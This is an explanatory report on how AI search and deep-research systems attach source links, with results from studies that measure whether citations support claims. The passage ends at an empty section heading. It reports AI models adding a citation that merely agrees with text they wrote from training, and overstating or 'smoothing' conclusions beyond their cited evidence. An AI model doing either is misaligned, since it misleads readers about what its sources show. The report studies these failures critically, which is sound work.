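# Why AI answers with source links still need checking against the original documents

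## How an AI system produces an answer with source links

AI assistants that search the web usually attach links to their answers so that readers can check where a statement came from. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer this with their models, and other developers build the same kind of tool for searching private document stores. The answer is written by a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text that produces new text piece by piece. The model retains much factual information from training, but that information stops at a certain date and comes with no record of its sources. Retrieval is meant to address both problems. Software searches for relevant documents and adds text from them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

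In this report, a claim is one checkable statement in an answer, complete enough to be true or false by itself. A citation is the marker or link that connects a claim to a source. Attribution is the act of assigning a claim to a source, whether a person or a system does it. The context is all the text a model has as input when it writes: the user's question, the developer's instructions and any text added by retrieval.

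### One question, one model

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual for developers who build on the company's Claude models, shows a short exchange about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon. According to the manual, the model searches for current or changing information and answers directly when established facts are enough. In this example it searches for "claude shannon birth date", even though a birth date looks like an established fact. The search service returns the address, title, date of last update and content of a Wikipedia page, and the content goes into the model's context.

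The model then gives Shannon's birth as April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The system attaches a citation to that sentence with the Wikipedia address, the page's title and an extract of up to 150 characters from the page. In the example, the extract contains Shannon's name, his dates and the start of a list of his professions. It confirms the birth date but not the birthplace, so a reader who wants to check the birthplace has to open the page.

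Readers cannot easily tell from the link what the model read before writing. A search engine shows a short extract from each page, called a snippet, which a model may read without opening the page. The manual for OpenAI's search tool lists separate actions for running a search, opening a page and searching within a page. A model can therefore write from a snippet, from a page it opened, or from the lines around a word it looked up, and the link looks the same in each case. The model also often consults more pages than it cites. OpenAI keeps the full list of consulted addresses separate from the inline citations, which show only the most relevant ones.

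Long documents do not always go into the model's context whole. Software splits them into short passages, called chunks, and retrieves the ones that seem closest in meaning to the question. It measures closeness by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that this comparison matches passages by topic, regardless of what they conclude. A search on the claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y brings up papers that mention both X and Y, whether they find that the treatment works, find that it fails, or study some unrelated mechanism. The model then has to work out what the evidence shows from the retrieved chunks alone.

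More text can drop out after that. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model writes and runs a small program that filters the search results before they reach its context. OpenAI lets developers choose how much search material the model gets. Both measures save money and keep out irrelevant text, but they may also keep out a qualification that appears two paragraphs below the retrieved passage.

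Private document stores work in much the same way, except that the developer supplies the passages. According to Anthropic's *Search results*, each citation carries the source and title that the developer provided, so if a document is mislabeled in the store, its citation will be too.

An AI system can link sources to specific parts of its answer. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* gives a sample answer about a weekend's weather in Chicago, along with a record of where each cited stretch of text starts and ends, which retrieved items are matched to it, and a confidence score for each match. The sentence about temperatures has one item, with a score of 0.87. The sentence about a slight chance of rain has two, with scores of 0.63 and 0.65. The opening forecast of partly cloudy weather has none. One of the links leads to a Google results page for Chicago weather, which will presumably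 show a different forecast a week later.

### Three ways of attaching a citation

None of these formats shows the reader when the system chose the source, though the timing matters a good deal. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sorts the common methods by that timing.

In the simplest method, generate-then-retrieve, the model writes its answer without any documents in its context, and software then searches for a source that fits. If a system handled the Shannon question this way, the model would produce the date from its training, and the software would then find the Wikipedia page and add the link. The page may well confirm the date, but the model would not have used it to write the answer.

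In retrieve-then-generate, the system first retrieves documents and puts them in the model's context. The model writes its answer without citations, and a second, independent search then adds them. That search may return a page that was never in the model's context. If it returns one that was, the link shows only that both searches found the page, not whether the sentence came from it, from another page or from training. Wallat and colleagues call citations from both methods unfaithful "by design", since the step that picks the source has no access to the process that produced the sentence.

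The remaining method is to give the model the retrieved documents and have it write the citation markers inline as it answers. Such a citation can reflect how the model produced the answer, because the document was available to it. Wallat and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed. The marker is also generated text, so a model can produce a sentence from its training and then add the number of a document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalization.

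*C²-Cite* (2026) describes systems that also add citations after the answer, but use signals inside the model to do so. These signals include attention patterns, which indicate what parts of the context the model weighted as it produced each word. The objection to a later search does not apply to these methods, since they at least examine the computation that produced the text. They need a second stage of processing, which takes extra computing time.

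The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of published methods that rely on external evidence retrieve it before the model writes, and 18% retrieve it afterwards. In another 20%, the evidence comes with the task, as when a user asks for a summary of a given text, and in 4%, retrieval and writing are interwoven. The mix in commercial products may differ a lot. The figures also don't show how many of the 58% have the model write its own citation markers.

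There are still good reasons to add citations late. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, tested four late methods and four inline methods on four datasets. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the most elaborate late method included 75% of the citations in the reference answers, against 37% for its inline counterpart. It also scored 42% against 21% on correctness, which combines how many of a method's citations were right with how many of the right ones it found. On FEVER, which tests the verification of single claims, the inline approach reached 94% correctness but included only 27% of the reference citations, while the late approach reached 75% correctness and included 74%. Saxena and colleagues recommend late citation as the default for high-stakes work and inline citation where precision matters most.

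Nearly all of their methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a model far weaker than those in current products, so the percentages should not carry over to those products. The recommendation has a more lasting limit, because none of their measures tests whether a source influenced the text. They cover only whether a system found the expected sources, whether the evidence backs the answer and how long the system took. A developer who follows the recommendation may well get more useful links, but will give up on links that record where the answer came from.

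### Several agents, one report

For longer questions, companies now offer deep research systems, which search for sources, read them and write a long report with citations, usually using several agents. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the previous one. *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which smaller models go through the search results and write summaries, and a larger model, the orchestrator, assigns the tasks and turns the summaries into the final report.

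Anthropic described its Claude Research system in a June 2025 account that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes at length in the weblog post *Anthropic*. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents in parallel, each with its own context. The company's reason for this design is that "the essence of search is compression". No single context could hold everything the subagents read. The lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off a context that grows past 200,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text). According to Agentic AI's *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's later guidance, a subagent may process tens of thousands of tokens and return one or two thousand.

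The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that the design also has separate subagents for citations. jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes the prompts Anthropic released, describes how they work. The lead agent writes the report without citations and passes it to a citations agent, which may add links but may not change the text. So here too, the model writes with research findings in view, and the citations are added afterward. Because a citations agent can't edit, when it finds support for only half of a sentence, it can link the sentence or leave it unlinked, but can't weaken the claim to match the source.

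Open-source systems show the intermediate steps in more detail. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three of them and finds the same roles in each. A searcher condenses retrieved pages into summaries or extracts, a researcher turns these into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the cited report. The paper compares this process to a game of telephone. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a commercial search service returns extracts from the top three results and a written summary of them. A researcher running on a small model writes a note from this material, and the orchestrator, running on the much larger GPT-5.2, writes the report from the notes. A fact can therefore be rewritten three times between the web page and the reader. MS-Agent has more stages. A very small model summarizes each page, ignoring anything past 50,000 characters. Researchers then write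 evidence notes, a reporter drafts the chapters, and the orchestrator edits the draft.

The citations also pass from agent to agent, and they are lost unless each agent copies them. In AI-Q, every research note has its own numbered source list, so source 3 in one note and source 3 in the next are different pages, and the orchestrator has to renumber them all correctly. MS-Agent's researcher agents label each evidence note with a short code, and later agents cite the code instead of the web page. The orchestrator should replace the codes with web addresses at the end, but sometimes it does not, and the reader gets a reference that can't be followed to its source. In TrajectoryKit, the researcher agents' replies have no citation markers.

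In one case from AI-Q, a research note quoted the 1992 shareholder letter of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, with its web address, on the company's intention to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price. The orchestrator paraphrased the passage correctly but left out the link. The orchestrator can also cite a page when it has only the title, because it can call up a register, listed by title, of every address the agents have verified. Error rates differ widely from agent to agent.

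Developers find out what happened in a run by reading its trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, searches, retrieved text, tool calls, agent messages and outputs. Hirsch and colleagues had to add code to AI-Q to get a usable trace, which lists numbered events, each tagged with the agent responsible. Rasheed and colleagues object that such logs record an agent's actions but not the links between each claim and its evidence.

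### Five questions about one link

Asking whether a citation is "right" involves at least five separate questions, and they can have different answers for the same link. The Shannon example is simple enough to show how the questions differ.

- Does the cited source support the claim? To find out, someone has to read the Wikipedia page itself, well beyond the 150-character extract, and look for both the date and Petoskey.
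- Is the answer fair to all its sources? Each claim can have support while the answer leaves out a second page with a different birthplace. A faithful answer claims no more than its sources together warrant and omits nothing that would change the conclusion.
- Is it the right document? Wikipedia passes on a fact that other people established. The original, the document that first or officially stated it, would more likely be a birth record.
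- Did the source produce the answer? The model may well have had Shannon's birth date from its training before it searched. Citation faithfulness requires that the source supports the claim and also influenced the model in writing it.
- What does the record prove? A trace may show that the Wikipedia page entered the context at a certain point in the run. It takes further evidence to show that the model used the page, and a reading of the page to show that the claim is in it.

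## Whether the cited source says what the answer says

A source supports a claim if the source, read in full and on its own, states the claim or plainly implies it. Researchers also call this citation correctness. Support doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. For example, a page that gives a wrong date supports a claim that repeats that date. Even a correct claim is unsupported if its link leads to a page about something else.

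Checking a citation can show that the linked page supports a claim, but a well-supported answer may still be wrong. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and studied the AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. They graded the answers against criteria written by physicians and separately checked whether the cited pages supported the statements. The two scores were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), and Overviews without citations did about as well on the physicians' criteria as Overviews with them.

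### Hard cases

Many sentences contain more than one claim. If a sentence gives Claude Shannon's birth date and birthplace, and the cited page has only the date, the page supports half the sentence. An evaluator who must pass or fail the whole sentence will either accept the unsupported birthplace or reject the supported date. The usual remedy is to judge each claim separately.

An answer can also apply a correct number to the wrong group. Physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful statement to avoid for 2,065 of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues used, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained one. Suppose an AI answer cites the paper for the claim that 22% of Google's health Overviews contain harmful content. The number and the cited paper are right, but the paper supports the claim only for questions where physicians expected a particular mistake. Its discussion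 section describes the result more loosely, as misleading information "one-fifth of the time", so a checker who read only that section could easily accept the broader claim, which is why the definition refers to the whole source.

Some claims need two sources. A page on Shannon gives his birth year as 1916, and a page on Alan Turing gives 1912. Together they support the claim that Shannon was born four years after Turing, even if neither page mentions the other man. An evaluator who checks each link separately will conclude that neither supports the claim.

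An unsupported claim is easiest to miss when the cited page is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim. One parent in the health study asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. Anyone who skimmed those pages would have found material on head injuries and might have stopped checking.

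*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses five labels for how well cited pages support a claim. A claim is clear if a cited page states it explicitly, and vague if the page supports it only in broader terms. It is ambiguous if the cited pages conflict, as when one dates the film *Good Grief* to 2023 and another to 2024. It is incorrect if a cited page contradicts it. For example, one Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A claim is labeled "omitted" if no cited page addresses it. The study counts clear and vague claims as consistent with their sources and the rest as unsupported.

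The vague label lets in some doubtful cases. An Overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. One cited page listed that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another said the show usually runs about three and a half hours. These pages would support a guess about when the 2026 ceremony would end, but not a statement about its schedule. Xu and colleagues count the claim as consistent, though a stricter evaluator would not.

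### Citation recall and citation precision

Two fractions sum up support across a whole answer. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article on an early study of AI search, defines them in nearly these terms:

Citation recall = statements whose citations fully support them ÷ statements that need a citation

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

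An AI answer might have 10 sentences that need a citation and 12 citations. Nine of the citations support their sentences, and they cover six sentences between them. The other three citations follow three other sentences but don't support them. The tenth sentence has no citation. Recall, the share of sentences that are supported, is 6/10, or 60%. Precision, the share of citations that support their sentences, is 9/12, or 75%.

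Precision and recall can differ widely. A report with 40 claims and only four links, all of them good, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, and its readers have no source to check for the other 36 claims. If a system puts five links after every claim and one of the five is right, recall is 100% and precision is 20%, but readers may have to open five pages to find the support. Saxena and colleagues' inline methods tended towards sparse citation on single-claim questions. *DREAM* (2026) gives an extreme example of this, with two open-source research agents that scored below 5 out of 100 on citations, mainly because they rarely cited anything.

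The sentence about Shannon and Turing shows a flaw in the formulas. If it links to both pages, they fully support it together, so it counts as a success for recall. But if precision is applied strictly, both links count as failures, because neither page supports the whole sentence on its own. Evaluators have to decide whether to credit a link that provides only part of the evidence.

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the links a system placed with the links it could have placed. They build a citation table, with a row for each statement and a column for each source, and mark which sources each statement cites. A second table, with the same rows and columns, marks which sources support each statement, whether or not the system cited them there. Citation accuracy, their name for precision, is the share of cells marked in the citation table that are also marked in the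 support table. Citation thoroughness is the share of cells marked in the support table that are also marked in the citation table.

The worked example has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations are correct, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support table has ten marks, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Thoroughness is stricter than recall. If three pages support a statement, one good link is enough for the reader and for recall, but it gives only a third of the possible thoroughness.

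A further measure is the share of unsupported statements among the six that bear on the question. One of them has no support in any listed source, so the share is 1/6, or 17%. Another links to the wrong page but counts as supported because a different listed page backs it up, even though a reader who follows the link won't find that support.

### How automated judges decide

Checking every cited page by hand takes too long in large studies, so researchers use software. It first splits each answer into statements and replaces pronouns with names, so that each statement makes sense alone. It then downloads the cited pages, and a judge compares each statement with their text.

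One kind of judge is a classifier that runs an entailment test. It receives the source text and the claim, and estimates whether anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. HallOumi, the open-source classifier that Agnoli and colleagues used, labels each claim supported or unsupported and gives a confidence score. The alternative is a general-purpose language model given written rules and examples. Xu and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning a numbered list of claims and the text of every cited page it could use, and asked for a label, a confidence score and the passage that justified the label. The methods overlap because a language model can also run an entailment test.

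Some errors occur before the judge compares any claim with its source. Xu and colleagues had people check how the software split 100 Overviews into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the software had missed 273 facts, roughly one in six, and nobody checked those against the sources. Downloads also fail, and Venkit and colleagues left out about 15% of the cited addresses because they could not read them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) estimate in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that 3% to 13% of cited addresses never existed.

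Agreement between automated judges and people varies widely. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, report 93% agreement for their entailment judgments. HallOumi's agreement was 81%, in a sample where chance alone would produce about 51%. Venkit and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between their language-model judge and human labels on 100 checks, where 1 would mean a perfect match. They call this moderate and list it as a limitation of their method, which needed about 80,000 such judgments.

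HallOumi was too harsh, erring mostly by rejecting statements that people found supported. In the sample of 100 statements, people found 67 supported and HallOumi found 54. They disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those people saw support where HallOumi did not. HallOumi therefore passed 51 of the 67 statements that people accepted (76%) and 3 of the 33 that they rejected (9%). If p is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should pass 0.76p + 0.09(1 − p) of all statements. It passed 47.1% of the full set, so p is about 57%. Agnoli and colleagues report a corrected figure of 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. The interval is wide because the correction is based on 100 statements.

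Grok's errors went the other way. It matched the human label on 98 of 100 claims and was too generous on the other two. But the sample had 20 claims for each of the five labels, while the clear label covers 85% of all claims in the study. Grok made one mistake among the 20 clear verdicts, and a sample that small can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 15%. Each percentage point of error on that label would affect more than 800 claims. If some claims labeled clear lack support, the published rate of unsupported claims is too low.

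### Measured rates, 2023 to 2026

The first large measurement was a 2023 study, described by Stanford HAI, in which crowd workers checked answers from four AI search engines to 1,450 queries. Recall averaged about 50% and precision about 75%. The most fluent and useful-looking statements were less likely to have support, while clumsy sentences pieced together from web pages often had it. All four products have since changed or disappeared, so these figures don't describe current products.

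Writers still quote the 2025 medical study SourceCheckup for its high failure rates. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access in which 50% to 90% of statements were not fully supported. Later studies cover newer products, but their results vary too much for a single figure to replace that range.

**Deep research systems.** In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 research tasks, written by specialists in 22 fields, to the deep research systems available in spring 2025. A Gemini model paired each statement with its link, removed duplicates and judged whether the linked page gave enough evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy was 90% for Perplexity Deep Research, 84% for Grok, 81% for Gemini and 78% for OpenAI. Although Perplexity was the most accurate, its reports had only about 31 supported citations each, compared with about 111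 for Gemini. The accuracy score measures only precision, because it leaves out statements without links.

The benchmark formula in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) calculates citation accuracy for each report and then averages the results, so a report with one citation counts as much as a report with a hundred. If the single citation and half of the hundred are right, the score is 75%, although only 51 of the 101 citations are right.

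Venkit and colleagues tested some of the same product lines on 303 questions in August 2025 and got lower scores. Citation accuracy was 79% for GPT-5 with deep research, 72% for YouChat, 62% for Copilot and 58% for Perplexity. Gemini's score is 50% in the paper's table but 40% in its text. More than half of the questions were slanted debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and it may well be harder to cite pages for a one-sided answer.

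The same paper reports that 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support in any listed source. That figure is hard to reconcile with the others. An average Perplexity report had about 30 statements, of which roughly seven were relevant, so 97.5% leaves less than one supported relevant statement per report. Yet the average report also had about six citations, and at 58% accuracy, three or four of them should be right. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant, or if the averages cover different sets of answers. Copilot's figures have the same problem. The citation accuracies are safer to use than the shares of unsupported statements.

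*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries, some of them from DeepResearch Bench, and checked three things about each citation: whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. Links worked at least 94% of the time for the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Pages were on topic in 81% to 96% of cases, but they supported the claim less often. GPT-5.4's links led to relevant pages 94% of the time, yet only 48% of its citations supported the claim, the same problem as in the head-injury example. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate at 77%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 49% and GPT-5 Mini 39%.

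Onweller and colleagues call this last check factual accuracy, but it tests whether the cited page supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. A statement fails if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves the judge uncertain. The method may understate support because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any it was not meant to cover. The team reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate the judge, but this was not an independent test of it.

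In a second experiment, the team varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, an agent could make. With two calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations were supported. That share fell to 46% with ten calls, 37% with 100 and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 61% at 50 calls and stayed close to that level up to 150. Relevance remained above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, because a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. The rule about preceding sentences is another possible explanation, since more material could lead to longer passages between citations.

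*DRACO* (2026) takes its tasks from requests to Perplexity's deep research product and scores reports against rubrics. According to an account from Harvard, several experts write and review each rubric, which has 39 criteria on average, and revise it if the current system can easily score above 90%. Citation quality is one of four graded categories, along with factual accuracy, depth of analysis and presentation. Perplexity's own system scored highest in all four. A rubric score measures how well a report meets the experts' criteria, so it can't be compared with a percentage of supported citations.

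Amani and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from all four companies through developer interfaces. They looked for support for each claim first in the citation directly after it, then in the answer's other citations, and then in search results the answer did not cite. The citation directly after the claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of all claims had support only in an uncited search result, and at least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the search returned.

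Those uncited results are a problem for the reader in particular, because the system had retrieved the address of the evidence but the answer didn't link to it. In the donated conversations, Grok's searches returned about 40 pages for each prompt, and its answers cited fewer than one on average.

The study also rated how factual the claims were, on a scale up to 5. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when they had no support. *ReportBench* (2025), which tests deep research systems on academic surveys, found a different pattern. In OpenAI's reports, 79% of cited statements matched their source, while 96% of uncited statements were factually correct. These percentages measure different things, and the uncited statements were probably easier to get right, since much common knowledge goes without a citation. Still, a missing link is weak evidence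 that a claim is false.

Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 of Google's AI Overviews between March 13 and April 21, 2026, by entering trending searches. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page addressed the claim. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with each other.

Some of those failures come from the method. The software did not read social media pages or videos, and more than half of the unsupported claims appeared in Overviews that cited at least one. If all those pages and videos did support the claims, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to 5.3%. Overviews also showed live temperatures and forecasts, which had changed by the time the software downloaded the cited pages. Only 48% of claims on climate topics passed, compared with 95% on health.

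Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for the same product five months later. Only 47% of the cited statements they could test had support, or 57% after the correction for HallOumi's underestimate of support. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims without a citation.

### Why the rates differ so much

The studies share a vocabulary but count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Where it looks for support | Claims without a citation | Share with support |
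|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Statement with its link | The linked page | Left out | 78–90% (deep research) |
| Venkit and colleagues, citation accuracy | Statement with its citation | The cited page | Left out | 50–79% (deep research) |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence with its citation | The cited page | Assigned to the next citation in the passage | 39–77% (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models) |
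| Amani and colleagues | Single claim | The citation directly after it | Counted | 30–46% |
| Xu and colleagues | Single claim | Any page the Overview cites | Counted | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Statement | Pages cited for that statement | Left out | 47%, or 57% corrected |

The failure rate can look low when it counts individual claims and high when it counts whole answers. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of the same Overviews, those they could check, contained at least one such claim. SourceCheckup's range of 50% to 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to single statements or whole responses. Unsupported claims also cluster in certain Overviews. An average Overview had 13 claims, so if unsupported claims were spread at random, only about 22% of Overviews would be free of them, but the actual share was 42%.

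The two studies of Google are the most comparable because both include health. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, and Agnoli and colleagues found support for 47% to 57% of statements. Part of the gap arises because a statement can contain several claims. If it contains three, each with an independent 95% chance of support, all three will be supported about 86% of the time. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page in the Overview, while Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages cited for the statement, so a statement with the wrong link could pass the Xu test but fail the Agnoli one.

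The AI judges further widen the gap between the results, because Grok's known errors were accepting unsupported claims, while HallOumi's were mostly rejecting supported ones. Correcting for HallOumi's errors adds ten percentage points to the share of claims judged supported. If Xu and colleagues had counted vague support as a failure, their overall rate of unsupported claims would have risen from 11% to 15%.

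The two studies also used different kinds of questions. The health part of Xu and colleagues' sample consists of 74 Overviews for trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used realistic medical conversations with a median length of 31 words, many of which call for detailed clinical advice. They suggest that their harder questions help to explain the gap, but their own results are only modest evidence for this, because support fell from 52% on the least complex questions to 46% on the most complex. Google may also have changed the product between April and September. Neither team ran the other's judge on its own answers, so nobody can say how much each cause contributes.

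Counting uncited claims would widen the gap again. Agnoli and colleagues' 47% is closer to precision, because it covers only statements with citations. Adding the 4,996 uncited factual statements to the 12,175 cited ones gives a rough recall of 33%, or 40% with the correction for HallOumi. By that estimate, a reader with a medical question could confirm between a third and two fifths of an Overview's factual statements by following the links beside them.

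## Whether the answer is fair to its sources taken together

An answer may be unfaithful to its sources even if every citation supports its claim, because it can overstate what the sources show together or leave out something that matters.

In September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated (*ConflictScore*, 2026). It retrieved several reliable pages, some of which described exceptions such as severe allergies, but answered that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone. Anyone who opened one of the supporting pages would have found the recommendation but not the exceptions, which were on other pages.

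Many automated checks pass a claim as soon as one source supports it, so they miss contradictions in the others. Liu and colleagues instead compare each claim with every document. In their worked example, each of the answer's six claims has at least one supporting document, so a conventional check would score the answer 100%, even though other documents contradict four of the claims.

An answer can also drop a condition that no source contradicts outright. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, cover both problems with the term smoothing. They call a claim smoothed if it meets three conditions:

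- It is a conclusion from several pieces of evidence.
- Some of that evidence supports at least part of it.
- As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the full body of evidence warrants.

One of their examples comes from a report by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on two ways of building models that handle both text and images. One way turns an image into a series of tokens, which the model predicts one after another as it does words. The other, diffusion, starts from random noise and refines it into a picture. Luna concluded that image tokens looked more promising. It cited the paper on Emu3, a token model, which reports that people preferred Emu3's images to those of the diffusion model SDXL. But Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automated test shown in a table in the same paper, and other cited papers found that diffusion or hybrid designs needed less computation or improved more with scale.

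A reader can't find this failure by clicking one link per sentence. The source linked beside the conclusion does support it, but the evidence against the conclusion is in sources linked to other sentences, or in a part of the same paper that the reader has no reason to look for.

### The scoring method

Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing with a five-step procedure, SmoothScore. A small model, GPT-5-mini, carries out the first four steps.

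It first extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words. The instructions require keeping every hedge and condition, since omitting them would make a careful report look careless.

Next, two agents read the full text of every document the report cites. The support agent collects quotations that back the claim, and the skeptic agent collects quotations that contradict, limit or qualify it. Both rate how strongly each quotation bears on the claim.

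In the third step, the model works out which aspects of the claim the documents discuss. For the image claim, one aspect is how the two approaches compare in performance and efficiency, and another is how well each fits the way developers train language models. The fourth step groups the quotations by aspect, regardless of which agent found them. This puts Emu3's win in the human ratings next to its lower score on the automated test.

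Finally, the larger GPT-5 acts as judge. It reads the claim with the sorted evidence and looks for the smallest revision that would make the claim faithful:

| Score | Revision needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | An added caveat, with the claim otherwise unchanged |
| 3 | A change to its scope, comparison or certainty, though its direction survives |
| 4 | Substantial narrowing, or an explicitly mixed conclusion |
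| 5 | A different conclusion |

The image claim scored 4. Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 and above as materially misleading.

### Results for seven systems

The team chose 125 questions from four benchmarks, keeping only open-ended ones that call for combining many documents. Seven systems produced reports containing 5,674 main conclusions. The table covers ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets, with 65 questions about AI research. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents.

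| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Documents per report | Cited links opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 10 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% | 19 | 1% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 10 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 22 | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | 17 | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | 39 | unknown |

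The gap between Gemini and the two GPT-5.6 systems appeared on all four datasets. Between 85% and 93% of Gemini's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 23% to 32% of Luna's and 25% to 27% of Sol's. On ResearcherBench, Gemini's and Luna's reports each averaged about seven main conclusions. By these scores, six or more of Gemini's seven needed a material correction, compared with two of Luna's.

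These percentages can't be compared with the citation rates measured by Onweller and colleagues or Xu and colleagues, because SmoothScore examines only a report's conclusions. Those are the part a hurried reader is most likely to remember.

Smoothed claims often combine findings that nobody has tested together. One report recommended three techniques for making a large model run faster and said that using them all "ensures" speed at any size. The sources showed savings from each technique in particular settings, but none tested all three together. Other claims omit an experiment's conditions or present partial progress as a solution. A claim that one method "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training on hospital data scored 5 because the sources showed only that the method reduces the problem.

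### Pages cited and pages read

Systems that cite more documents tend to smooth more, with a correlation of 0.37 across combinations of system and dataset. Much of that correlation comes from Gemini, which cites and smooths the most. Within a single system the correlation is only 0.03, so there is little reason to think that a report with 30 sources is less faithful than one with 10 from the same system.

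Whether the system read its sources seems more important. Luna worked mainly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and in 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports it opened none of the pages it cited. A snippet that short will often contain a finding without its limitations. The figures for the Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form. These figures count only the pages that a model separately fetched in full, but the model may also have read a good deal of text in the search results. QUEST opened far more of its cited pages than any other system, yet it smoothed more than Luna. When QUEST opens a page, it receives extracts that another model selected to suit what QUEST was looking for, and that selection could easily filter out the qualifications.

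To test the effect of reading the sources directly, Singha Roy and colleagues then had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the questions, with the full text of the originally cited documents in the context and web search turned off. In some runs they also told the models to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements and avoid combining findings into a stronger claim.

| Share of claims scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
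|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change helped Luna much on its own, but together they removed more than half of the smoothed claims from both models. The instructions describe almost exactly what the judge penalizes, so some improvement is unsurprising. Still, the results show that the models can follow them, and do so better with the documents in view.

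Telling an AI to be accurate can make its summaries overgeneralize more. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the single papers or abstracts they summarized. Twenty of 100 medical abstracts stated their results as broad generalizations, for example by describing a whole category of patients instead of the people in the study. Of DeepSeek's summaries of those abstracts, 46 did so when the model was simply asked for a summary, and 87 did when it was told to avoid inaccuracies. AI summaries of full articles were also nearly five times as likely as expert-written ones to generalize broadly. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, but they were given the text, so missing pages can't fully explain why AI summaries smooth over a study's limits. *Generics in science communication*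 (2026) suggests another explanation, since it found that language models rated broad scientific conclusions as more credible than laypeople and experts did.

Liu and colleagues found that asking for balance made almost no difference. When they gave GPT-5.4 Mini passages that disagreed with each other, 51% of the claims in its answers had evidence both for and against them. With their strongest request for a balanced answer, the figure was 50%. The measure may partly explain this, since an answer that sets out each side in turn can still contain many claims that some document contradicts.

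### How far to trust the scores

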